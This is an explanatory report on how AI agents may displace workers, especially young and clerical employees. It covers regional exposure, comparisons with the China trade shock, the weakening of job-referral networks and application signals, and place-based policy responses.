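AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have rapidly become better at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. AI could not necessarily fill the same share of jobs, because a freelance project has a clear brief and an end, and many jobs have neither.

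Most exposure scores date from before this rise. The most widely used come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether AI, perhaps with extra software, could at least halve the time each task takes. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, explains that human experts and an early version of GPT-4 supplied the answers. AI may now be able to halve the time taken by tasks that they ruled out.

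The scores also rate tasks one at a time. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) give the example of a paralegal. AI might be able to do 80% of a paralegal's tasks, yet the job looks safe because someone has to decide what to research first and when to consult a partner in the firm. An agent that plans its own work can take over some of those decisions too.

Exposure scores can also exaggerate the threat. If AI halves the cost of a service, customers may buy so much more of it that the firm still needs all its staff. An out-of-date score can still rank places correctly, as long as newer models have increased the share of tasks AI can do by similar amounts in most office jobs.

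AI adoption has grown more slowly than AI capability. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite a survey in which the share of American workers using tools like ChatGPT rose from 30% in December 2024 to 38% a year later. In surveys, the share is 84–97% among programmers but only 22% in public service roles. Workers in occupations with higher exposure scores tend to use AI more, with a correlation of about 0.67.

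### Fewer openings for the young

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms. They grouped occupations into five levels of exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

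Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have employed 110 young people by June 2026 for every 100 at the start. They employed 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, as in the factory areas that competed with Chinese imports, and much less from dismissals or resignations. The fall is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, which new recruits lack.

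Critics dispute whether AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others pointed to excessive hiring by technology firms and to the effects of the pandemic and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, or allowed for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

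They acknowledge three weaknesses:

- Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
- The gap shrinks when they account for how much schooling each occupation requires. A slump in graduate hiring with some other cause could therefore look like an effect of AI, though AI could itself have caused such a slump.
- The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which include too many large firms and too many exposed occupations.

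They present the gap as an early warning, not an estimate of AI's effect. Interest rates alone do not easily explain a pattern that depends on both age and type of AI use, so AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but nobody can yet say how much.

### Why the national totals have barely moved

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no fall in the number of job advertisements from firms and industries that use more AI. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, found that after ChatGPT's release, firms more exposed to AI gave a smaller share of their advertisements to jobs that AI could automate. Both results can be true. If a firm replaces ten advertisements for accounts clerks with ten for sales staff, its total stays the same, but the openings for clerks are gone. Liu and Webber studied only totals, and caution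 that particular groups of workers could still have lost out.

The share of Americans in exposed occupations also changed little between ChatGPT's release and February 2026, according to InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?*. A shortfall confined to people in their early twenties would hardly show in a figure covering all ages.

*AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts announced in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of all the cuts recorded by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Only 1,265 of those cuts were announced in October. Employers may cite AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. The total is also small compared with the roughly 30 million jobs that Americans lose to layoffs and business closures in an ordinary year, according to EIG.

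Goldman Sachs economists concluded in November 2026 that AI had not yet caused a wave of layoffs. They expect firms to hire little and lay off few people through 2027, and AI to displace more workers after that. They also warn that the full effect may appear only in a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations fell sharply and did not recover. Even with few layoffs, low hiring already makes it hard for young people to find a first job.

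### Have places that use more AI lost jobs?

National figures cannot show whether the losses are concentrated in particular towns. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared 722 commuting zones between 2010 and 2021, using much the same method as the studies of Chinese imports. A zone's exposure depends on how many American firms in its industries use AI. Huang predicted this exposure from AI use in European industries and each zone's mix of industries in 1990.

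The share of people in work fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone with high exposure (the 75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (the 25th), and the average wage fell by 3% more. Manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skilled workers bore most of the loss. Men lost more than women, and the youngest and oldest workers lost more than those in between.

These results provide little evidence about how chatbots affect office work. The whole period came before ChatGPT, and Huang's definition of AI includes machine vision and the self-driving vehicles that move goods around warehouses and factories. That may be why the job losses resemble those from earlier automation.

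Like the import studies, these estimates cannot show the effect on the country as a whole, so Huang built a model to estimate it. In the model, each extra firm in a thousand that adopts AI changes the national employment rate by anything from a fall of 0.20 percentage points to a rise of 0.15, depending on how much money AI saves. Large savings raise incomes and lower prices, so people spend more on work that AI cannot do, whereas AI that saves little replaces workers without creating much new demand.

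### The most exposed places are prosperous

The places most exposed to AI are very different from the places where factories closed. Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job advertising site, scored 386 metropolitan areas for exposure to AI. It first rated almost 2,900 skills by how much AI could change the way people use them, then calculated the share of highly changeable skills in each sector. Each area's score is the average of these shares, weighted by the mix of jobs that employers advertised there in the year to May 2026.

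San Jose, in Silicon Valley, scored highest, at 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington, D.C. (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The average was 44. Homosassa Springs in Florida and Gettysburg in Pennsylvania, where many advertised jobs are in factories, health care and shops, scored lowest, at about 40. Today's AI works mainly with text, code and data, so the most exposed places are those where people earn high salaries from such work.

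The score misses differences that matter for small towns because it gives each sector the same value everywhere. A town whose hospital employs mostly nurses scores the same as one where a hospital group handles its billing for the whole region.

Some researchers have projected how many jobs each place will lose. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Tufts University, estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are at risk over the next two to five years, with a plausible range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Silicon Valley has the highest expected losses of any major metropolitan area, and university towns such as Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor are among the 25 cities most at risk. By design, the projection excludes any new jobs that AI creates, so it does not forecast total employment.

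Gupta and Kumar's figures for five technology regions in 2030 are also projections, and the differences between the regions come from an assumption. For each occupation, they multiply a task-based score, which is the same everywhere, by the share of AI's potential use that they expect a region to have reached:

regional score = task-based score × *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(year − midpoint)))

Here *L* is the highest level adoption can reach, *k* is how quickly it rises, and the midpoint is the year when it is halfway there. With Gupta and Kumar's values for 2030, adoption is about 91% in the San Francisco area and 69% in New York. Every occupation therefore scores about a quarter lower in New York than in San Francisco, regardless of what is happening to jobs in either city. They find that 93% of the occupations they analysed will be at moderate risk in San Francisco by 2030. But the highest scores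 they highlight, between 0.43 and 0.47, are well below their high-risk threshold of 0.65.

### Clerical workers in smaller places

Exposure measures how much AI could change a person's job, but not how hard it would be for them to find another. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) combined the two in a Brookings study, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. They scored occupations on four things that help people recover from losing a job: savings, skills that other employers can use, living in a densely populated job market, and being under 55.

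Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt, such as software developer, lawyer and financial manager. Another 6.1 million were in highly exposed occupations with a very low capacity to adapt. Most of these people do clerical work, and the largest groups are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (965,000).

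Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million workers. Mark Muro, who co-wrote the study, told CBS News that this reflects the jobs women do, not their ability. Molly Kinder, who is also a Brookings researcher, has likewise described the people at risk as largely women without degrees. The male factory workers at the centre of Wilson's account and Huang's results for 2010 to 2021 are therefore both poor guides to who would lose work first.

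These vulnerable occupations make up 3.9% of jobs nationally and from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan areas. The share is especially high in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, because these places have many administrative jobs. Large cities have more of these workers in total.

The size of the local job market matters because a secretary laid off in a small one may find few other offices nearby. A software developer in San Jose is more exposed to AI but has many more employers to try. Manning and Aguirre cite research from Sweden in which people in thinly populated areas lost much more income after a layoff than similar people in densely populated ones.

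That advantage could disappear if AI reduces the need for developers everywhere, because even in a city with many software firms, those firms would not be hiring developers. The evidence behind the index comes mostly from local layoffs, after which other employers were still hiring for similar work. The index also leaves out job contacts, although Manning and colleagues mention professional networks as one of the strengths of well-paid workers.

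Even the worst-placed metropolitan area would lose only about 7% of its jobs if all the vulnerable ones disappeared at once. By comparison, unemployment in Southeast Chicago reached 40% after the steel mills closed. Losses could be much heavier in particular neighbourhoods, but these studies do not include results for areas smaller than a metropolitan area.

### Will it be like the China shock?

EIG argues that AI is unlikely to do the lasting local damage that Chinese imports did, because it threatens different workers in different places. The table compares the workers most exposed to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 with those who now have at least half their tasks exposed to AI.

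| | Chinese imports | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| Share of the group with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Share of the group in the best-paid third of workers | about a third | 43% |
| Exposure in the ten most exposed commuting zones, compared with the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

Each difference should make recovery easier. Among manufacturing workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports, the lowest-paid lost more than a year's earnings over the next 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. A local economy can also absorb scattered losses more easily than the closure of its main employers.

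The argument is persuasive for the average exposed worker but much less so for clerical staff. Manning and colleagues identify 6.1 million workers, about as many as the 6 million EIG counts as most exposed to Chinese imports, and they too have few savings and narrow skills. But they are more spread out. Their share of jobs in the worst-placed metropolitan area is about 1.8 times the national average, compared with 5.8 times for import-exposed workers in the ten zones most exposed to imports.

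AI exposure may also look evenly spread partly because of how EIG measures it. Competition from China did not affect 82% of workers at all, so the few places that made shoes or toys stood out. Every town has some office work, so differences in AI exposure will always look small. Actual losses could be more concentrated if AI replaces one kind of office work, such as answering customers' calls, well before the rest. If losses are evenly spread, displaced workers will have fewer places to move to.

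EIG also considers the opposite case, in which AI spreads quickly and most of the exposed 27% lose their jobs. It thinks this is unlikely because data centres take years to build. It adds that the central bank could cut interest rates in response to a national slump, and that this would help more than it did when job losses were concentrated in a few factory towns. An economy transformed by AI would also be growing fast, it says. Lower interest rates would help less, though, if firms met the extra demand by using more AI instead of hiring. EIG accepts that comparisons with the China shock would be useless in such a case.

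Bhaskar Chakravorti, the Tufts dean behind the Digital Planet index, fears that the knowledge hubs could become a new Rust Belt. He singles out 14 metropolitan areas, including San Jose, Raleigh-Durham and Boston, and expects their job losses to be 3.6 times as high as those in traditional manufacturing areas (Angelo, 2026, *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*). He and EIG broadly agree on where exposure is highest but disagree about what would happen next. EIG expects graduates to find other good jobs, as they did after earlier shocks, whereas Chakravorti doubts that AI will simply move people into higher-value work. That record supports EIG's view, but none of the earlier shocks reduced demand for graduates' own skills across the country.

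Chakravorti also expects displaced professionals to be more politically effective than factory workers were, because "they know their congressman's phone number". If he is right, help could go first to the people with the most savings and influence, and later to clerical workers in smaller towns.

### A call centre closes in Wisconsin

Call centres are a good place to look for early local losses because a single site can employ hundreds of people and AI can now handle many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since the records began in 2009. In July 2026, Uber cut 10% of its customer service team in favour of AI,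 according to *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026), but that team is spread around the world.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, doubts that AI is replacing such workers on a large scale. In a note quoted by Fortune, he wrote that unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. Both countries have large call-centre industries. But unemployment was high in 2021 because of the pandemic, and a 5% fall in one industry could easily be too small to show in a national rate.

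In March 2026, the American cable company Charter confirmed that it would close its call centre in Appleton, Wisconsin, which employed 313 people (Neenan, 2026, *Charter Closing Appleton, Wis. Call Center in May*). The largest group affected was the 119 technical support staff, according to the local radio station Duke FM (2026). Employees could move to another of Charter's technical repair sites or apply for other jobs with the company, including at its call centre in Fond du Lac. Those without a new post by 21 May would receive severance pay.

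Appleton lost the kind of work AI can do, but the evidence does not show that AI caused the loss. Charter's spokesman talked of delivering information, training and technology to its staff more efficiently, which could describe either automation or an ordinary merger of sites. Charter had also laid off call-centre workers in Maine. A commentator in Mainebiz's *Static on the line* linked those cuts to AI, arguing that employers cut or stop hiring first in the roles that are easiest to automate, but this is an outsider's interpretation of the company's motives.

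It is also a small case. The first steel mill to close in Southeast Chicago employed 2,400 people, nearly eight times as many. Other industries offer a better guide to what a large closure does to a small town. After a meatpacking plant closed in Lexington, Nebraska, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City studied earlier mass layoffs in similar communities. *Mass Layoffs Can Disproportionately Disrupt Small Communities* reports that after those layoffs employment fell, the labour force shrank and more people moved away.

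## Would AI displacement cut communities off from jobs in the way Wilson described?

Writers worried about AI's effect on towns often compare those towns with the old steel cities. Jick and Usher (2026), in *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, call Youngstown "a symbol for what can happen when America stands idly by" as markets force abrupt change on communities. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a loop closer to Wilson's account, in which a region loses people and tax revenue, so its schools, transport, shops and public services get worse. The most mobile residents then leave, and those who remain bear the consequences.

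The economist Michael Hicks is more optimistic about the country as a whole but shares the concern about local harm. He points out that the United States gained far more jobs than the 7.9 million factory jobs it lost between 1979 and 2009, but the harm was concentrated in particular communities. He expects AI to follow the same pattern.

There is little evidence so far to test these three arguments. No study measuring AI's effect on local job networks seems to have appeared by December 2026. The table separates researchers' measurements from inferences based on earlier job losses.

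| Wilson's step | Evidence on AI so far | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work leaves | Firms are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations | Particular towns will lose much of their work |
| 2. Employed families leave | None found | Young and qualified people will go first |
| 3. Those who stay lose job contacts | None found on contacts, but AI-written applications tell some employers less | Contacts will have fewer openings to pass on, and people without contacts will suffer most |
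| 4. Joblessness compounds and reaches the next generation | None found, and too early to tell | Children will suffer as they did after earlier job losses |

### Does the work leave a place or an occupation?

When Chicago's factories closed, the suburbs were still hiring, so a contact there could have helped a laid-off worker find a job. AI could remove that option. If insurers in Ohio and Oregon started using the same claims software in the same month, a claims clerk's friends in both states would have no vacancies to mention, and moving would help less too.

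Gupta and Kumar project that regions that adopt AI more slowly will reach San Francisco's 2027 level of risk by 2030, so a contact in one of those regions' cities might stay useful for two or three years longer. But this delay follows from the adoption speeds they assumed, so the projection is not evidence that the delay will occur.

Job losses could also spread between related occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) maps occupations by how easily people can move between them. Management and administrative support are at the centre of the map, and the review warns that large losses in such clusters could cut the usual routes between jobs. A receptionist who might once have become a payroll clerk would find fewer payroll jobs as well. Manning and colleagues suggest that the number of jobs available may then matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

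The evidence for step 1 is mixed. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, divides the workforce into groups by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment among people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT was released, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little sign that AI had reduced job advertisements in exposed occupations. Neither paper shows a town losing most of its jobs.

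Local losses are still possible, because some firms put hundreds of back-office staff on one site, as Charter did in Appleton. The replacement jobs may also appear elsewhere, as they did in Wilson's account. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that new kinds of work arise mainly in cities, while displaced rural workers have fewer local vacancies and less access to the skills and infrastructure that AI-related work requires. Data centres will not replace the lost jobs. According to Hicks, about 70% of data centres do AI processing for users outside the area and need almost no workers.

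### Who could leave?

Younger people cope better after ordinary layoffs, partly because they move. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Gathmann and colleagues (2020) in which employment among workers aged 51 to 65 was still 3.4 percentage points lower four years after a mass layoff. Workers under 50, who were more willing or able to move, had almost no loss. Manning and Aguirre also cite Moretti and Yi (2024), who found that displaced workers did better in larger labour markets and that graduates benefited most.

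If AI followed this pattern, a small town that lost its offices would keep its older clerical workers and lose its younger graduates, much as the British coalfields did. Graduates leave because cities offer them jobs, but the cities with the most graduate jobs are also among the places most exposed to AI. If firms there hire fewer beginners, graduates have less reason to move. A town might then keep more of its qualified residents than Wilson's Chicago neighbourhoods did, but still have little work for them.

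Job changes are already at a ten-year low, according to LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026), which attributes this to interest rates and economic uncertainty, not AI. Fewer job changes mean fewer new links between workplaces. In the Italian study of closed factories, the most useful contacts were former colleagues who had recently changed jobs, and fewer people now fit that description.

### Contacts who stay but lose their jobs

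Job contacts can fail even if nobody moves away. Suppose a claims supervisor has recommended a dozen neighbours to her employer. If AI replaces her department, she still lives among the same people but has no employer to recommend them to. She is also looking for work herself, so she competes with them for news of vacancies.

This is the version of Wilson's third step that AI seems most likely to produce, because it requires only layoffs or a hiring freeze. It would also be easier to reverse than the departures he described. The supervisor can help her neighbours again once she finds another job, whereas a family that moved away in 1975 may have lost touch for good.

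Referrals could decline before anyone is laid off. Smith found that workers with a weak standing at work were reluctant to vouch for others, because a bad recommendation could hurt them more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a German study by Abeliansky and colleagues (2024), in which workers more exposed to industrial robots had worse mental health, partly because they feared losing their jobs. Office workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may also become less willing to risk recommending a neighbour. This is an inference from two separate findings, neither of which is about AI's effect on referrals.

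How much this matters depends on whether the workers at risk find jobs through neighbours or through colleagues. In the American layoff study, neighbours helped low earners but made no difference to whether people who had earned more than $50,000 found work. A software developer in San Jose would therefore lose little if the neighbours lost their jobs. Clerical workers might lose more, although none of these studies looked at them separately.

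Former colleagues are a weaker safeguard for clerical workers than for professionals. Gyetvai and Zhu found that people in low-skill jobs, unlike those in high-skill jobs, gained most from former colleagues in their own occupation. If AI reduces demand for payroll clerks everywhere, a payroll clerk's most useful contacts will mostly be other payroll clerks facing the same fall in demand.

Many households would keep some connection to work. Most of the clerical workers at risk are women, and a partner who drives a lorry or works in a warehouse may still hear of vacancies at work. But a former secretary might not want those jobs, or be able to get them.

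### What changes without racial segregation?

Segregation kept Chicago's job losses within a few neighbourhoods. Secretaries and receptionists live all over a metropolitan area, so if many of them lost their jobs, most of their neighbours would still be working. The British coalfields, where joblessness is much less concentrated than it was in Wilson's Chicago, suggest that the result can be much milder.

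But American cities are still segregated. If residents of a mainly Black neighbourhood hold an unusually large share of a city's call-centre jobs, job losses that are small for the city as a whole could be large for that neighbourhood. Massey's arithmetic would then apply, and Black job seekers would face discrimination as they did in Wilson's Chicago. Exposure figures for whole metropolitan areas cannot show whether any such neighbourhoods exist.

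### Could joblessness still pass to the next generation?

In Wilson's account, adults lost their jobs first and their children were affected later, but AI may affect young people first. So far, the measured shortfall in employment is among people in their early twenties, whose parents mostly still have jobs. Those parents can set an example and pay the rent, but they cannot get their children into offices that have stopped hiring beginners.

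Young people's friends also tend to be about their own age. A 23-year-old whose friends are all looking for a first office job has fewer employed contacts and more rivals for any news of openings. In the earlier calculation, extra rivals alone nearly halved the chance of hearing about a job through a contact. The model therefore implies that joblessness could become concentrated in an age group instead of a neighbourhood, though nobody seems to have measured this.

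Harm to children whose parents lose work would take much longer to appear. *Changing Opportunity* measured incomes at age 27, and a child who is five in 2026 will turn 27 in 2048. The study gives good reason to expect some harm if parental employment falls across a community, whatever the cause. Wilson thought joblessness led to child poverty partly because the loss of men's jobs reduced marriage. That effect may be weaker with AI, because the clerical workers most at risk are mainly women.

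### When every application looks good

AI also changes how employers choose between applicants, even where it has displaced nobody. Tailoring an application used to take time, and able and interested applicants found it easier. Employers could therefore treat a good application as evidence of a good worker, or what economists call a signal. The signal stops working if software can write an equally good application for anyone in seconds.

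Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how much employers valued proposals tailored to the job on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers send a short proposal and a price, which ranged from $30 to $250. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. They then calculated how much less a worker with an ordinary proposal would have to charge to have the same chance of being hired as one whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher.

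| Advantage of one standard deviation | Worth before ChatGPT | Worth from late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better-tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Better reputation score on the site | $28 | $46 |

Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time to write were better tailored. Proposals also no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same site, and *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites it as part of the evidence that AI help can make cover letters less informative.

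The growing value of reputation matters for people without contacts because a reputation score, which records what earlier customers thought, is similar to a reference. If employers trust applications less and references more, newcomers and people long out of work are at a disadvantage. Employers seem to be relying more on reputation even though Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and the other visible facts about a freelancer explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

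Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by simulating a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Employers lost nothing overall, because lower pay made up for weaker recruits. Firms that hire this way therefore have little reason to look for a better method, though a firm choosing a permanent employee has more to lose from a mistake.

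The study cannot show whether employers turn to people they know, because more than 99.9% of applications came from freelancers who had never worked for the employer they applied to. But Montgomery's theory of referrals suggests why employers might. A good application could help an employer identify the productive workers among applicants nobody has recommended. If all those applicants send equally polished applications, the employer can only guess who is productive, and has more reason to hire through employees' friends.

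### Software that reads applications written by software

AI also makes applications easier to write, so employers receive more of them. The staffing company Robert Half found that 48% of British employers had had problems with AI-generated CVs or other application materials, and about two-thirds said AI-generated applications were slowing their hiring. Employers are responding with more automation, including interviews conducted by AI, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026).

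Both recruiters and software make mistakes when judging applicants. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that screening software favours some models' writing, whatever the candidate's quality. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated how an AI screener's bias towards text like its own would affect shortlists in different occupations. Simple changes, such as different instructions or a majority vote between several models, greatly reduced the bias.

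A referral can help an applicant avoid some AI screening, because an employee can ask a manager to look at a particular application, while someone with no contact at the firm has to pass the screening first. AI screening could therefore widen the gap between people with and without contacts, even if it treated every written application fairly.

### Are employers relying more on referrals?

Petra Eggenhofer-Rehart of the Vienna University of Economics and Business told Jungbauer (*Jobsuche*, 2026) that recommendations could regain importance as applications become harder to tell apart. *Why professional networking is a job search asset that AI can't replace* (2026), an Associated Press article published in the Jamaica Gleaner, contains similar advice, some of it from staff at LinkedIn and Indeed, whose businesses depend on people looking for work online.

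The figures show that referred applicants are much more likely to be hired than others, but not that their advantage has grown. *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report* (Niderost, 2025) summarises data from customers of Gem, a recruiting software company, on 1.2 million hires between June 2021 and May 2025. Referred applicants were 11 times as likely to be hired as people who applied through job boards or company websites. In 2016, another software company, Lever, reported that employers hired one in 16 referred candidates and one in 152 ordinary applicants (Maurer, 2016), which made referred candidates 9.5 times as likely to be hired.

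But it has become harder to get hired at all. Gem's customers make roughly one hire for every 200 applications. Job boards and company websites supply about 90% of applications but only half of hires, which implies that about one in 360 of these applicants is hired. Referred applicants are hired at 11 times that rate, or about one in 33. For both groups, the odds are about half what they were in Lever's figures. This comparison is rough because the two companies have different customers. Gem's data also end before the latest surge in AI-written applications.

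Other recent figures also come without earlier ones to compare them with. LinkedIn reports that applicants are 3.6 times as likely to be hired if they are connected on its site to someone who works at the company. The Austrian insurer Uniqa told Jungbauer that about 1,000 of the 20,000 applications it received in a year came through referrals, and that it did not interview everyone its staff recommended. All these comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of a referral, because employees tend to recommend people who suit the job and might have got it anyway.

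Employers have other ways to cope with large numbers of applications. Gem's customers conducted 33% more interviews per hire than in 2021. Of the candidates whom recruiters approached and hired, 46% were already in the company's files, up from 26% in 2021. Many were past applicants, so a person without contacts can benefit from having applied before. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs, which would let people prove themselves without anyone to vouch for them.

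### Can people manage without local contacts?

Wilson's job seekers depended on people they met in person, but someone in a small town can now contact former classmates, recruiters and strangers anywhere online. Rekius McGee, a 24-year-old looking for marketing work, told the Associated Press that he had missed chances to meet people because of the pandemic, so he contacts college alumni online and keeps in touch with interviewers who turned him down. The LinkedIn experiments showed that weak online ties lead to jobs, especially in digital industries, but AI can do much of the work in those industries.

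Remote jobs have the same limitation. They let a resident of a town without vacancies work for a firm elsewhere, which Wilson's South Side factory workers could not do. But the work people can do from home on a computer mostly involves text and data, so AI can often do it too. A remote vacancy may also attract applicants from the whole country. And Manning and Aguirre note that professional networks are still concentrated in particular places, even as remote work spreads.

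AI can help people apply for jobs. Jungbauer describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with about 480,000 job seekers, in which software that improved their applications raised hiring by 7.8% and pay by 8.4%. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* describes what appears to be the same research, by Wiles and colleagues, and explains that the software made CVs clearer but did not generate text. Clearer writing can show employers a skill they would have missed, which would particularly help good workers who write badly. But part of the gain may have come from applicants with the software getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants without it, and that part would disappear once everyone had it.

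*Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* (2026) describes using AI to help people ask strangers for recommendations. This could give people without useful friends a way into a firm. But a stranger knows little about the person asking, and once anyone can produce a persuasive request, employees may trust such requests as little as employers trust cover letters. Only recommendations from people who have seen the job seeker work will keep their value, and someone who has been jobless for years has few such people to ask.

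### A town that depends on back-office work

A hypothetical town, with invented figures, has 10,000 working-age adults, 9,000 of whom have jobs. An insurer and a hospital group handle claims and bills there for the whole region, and they provide half the openings that residents hear about. As in the earlier calculation of job news, a job seeker has five contacts, who are employed at the same rate as everyone else in town, and each employed contact has a 5% chance of hearing of an opening in a given month.

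First, the two employers adopt AI and stop hiring, which reduces that 5% to 2.5%. A year later they lay off 1,500 people, so the share of residents in work falls from 90% to 75%. Then 500 people leave town. The table shows what happens to the job seeker at each stage, with two versions of the last stage.

| Stage | Chance of hearing of a job through a contact in a month | Chance of hearing of none in a year |
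|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 17% | 11% |
| The offices stop hiring | 9% | 33% |
| They also lay off 1,500 people | 6% | 50% |
| 500 jobless residents leave | 6% | 46% |
| 500 employed residents leave instead | 5% | 52% |

The hiring freeze reduces the monthly chance most, and it comes before anyone has lost a job, so a council that watched only for layoffs would miss it. The departures change the monthly chance by less than one percentage point, whoever leaves, even with the assumption in the last row that the employed residents' jobs disappear with them. If their employers replaced them, the departures would create openings. The effect would be larger if more people left, and Grand Boulevard in Chicago lost about two-thirds of its population.

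Contacts elsewhere help more if the job losses are local. Suppose that after the layoffs, two of the job seeker's five contacts live in a city where 90% of people have jobs. If employers there are hiring normally, the monthly chance rises from 6% to 10%. If AI has halved hiring there as well, it rises only to 7%. The job seeker would have to move, commute or work remotely to take most of the jobs these contacts hear about.

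The calculation leaves out the fall in spending by laid-off office workers, which may lead shops and restaurants to hire fewer people too. It also leaves out vacancies that the job seeker finds without help, which may be harder to get if employers pay less attention to written applications. New local employers could help as much as contacts in a thriving city. If they replaced all the lost openings, the monthly chance would recover to 11% even with the 1,500 still out of work, provided the new jobs suited people who had spent their careers processing claims.

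## Does bringing jobs to a declining place put its residents to work?

A new employer can help a town that has lost its offices, but only if it hires residents. American governments have used tax breaks to attract employers to poor places since the early 1980s. Some of these programmes brought in jobs, but many of the jobs went to commuters and newcomers.

### Why help a place as well as its people?

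Economists have traditionally opposed place-based policy. Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018), in *Jobs for the Heartland*, give three reasons: aid should go to poor people rather than poor places, poor regions were catching up anyway, and favouring one place might harm another. Residents may also gain little if people can move freely, because newcomers take the jobs and rising rents pass much of the money to landlords. Busso, Gregory and Kline (2013), in *Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy*, note that Glaeser and Joshua Gottlieb in 2008 called the case for encouraging disadvantaged people to stay in weak economies "extremely weak".

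Ten years later, Glaeser, writing with Austin and colleagues, argued for reconsidering aid to particular places because poor regions had stopped catching up and people had stopped moving to the richest ones. They also found that when employers want more workers, employment rises more in places where joblessness has long been high. They suggested larger employment subsidies in those places, but acknowledged that these could discourage people from moving somewhere better.

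Waiting for people to move can take decades. Hanson (2026), in *Righting Globalization's Wrongs*, notes that Pittsburgh took more than a generation to recover. Benefits protect incomes in the meantime but do not replace the jobs, and tariffs cannot prevent job losses caused by technology.

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, argues in Econofact's *Can Distressed Places be Revived?* (2026) that distressed towns cannot easily recover alone, and that creating jobs in them is not a zero-sum game. One of his examples is Gloversville, New York, which made 90% of the gloves sold in the United States between 1880 and 1950. More than one in six of its residents are now poor.

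Moving jobs to a distressed town could raise total employment, as an invented example shows. A firm can put 100 jobs in either a distressed town or a booming city. In the town, 50 of the people it hires would otherwise be jobless. In the city, only 20 would be, because the rest could easily find other work. Choosing the town therefore puts 30 more people in work.

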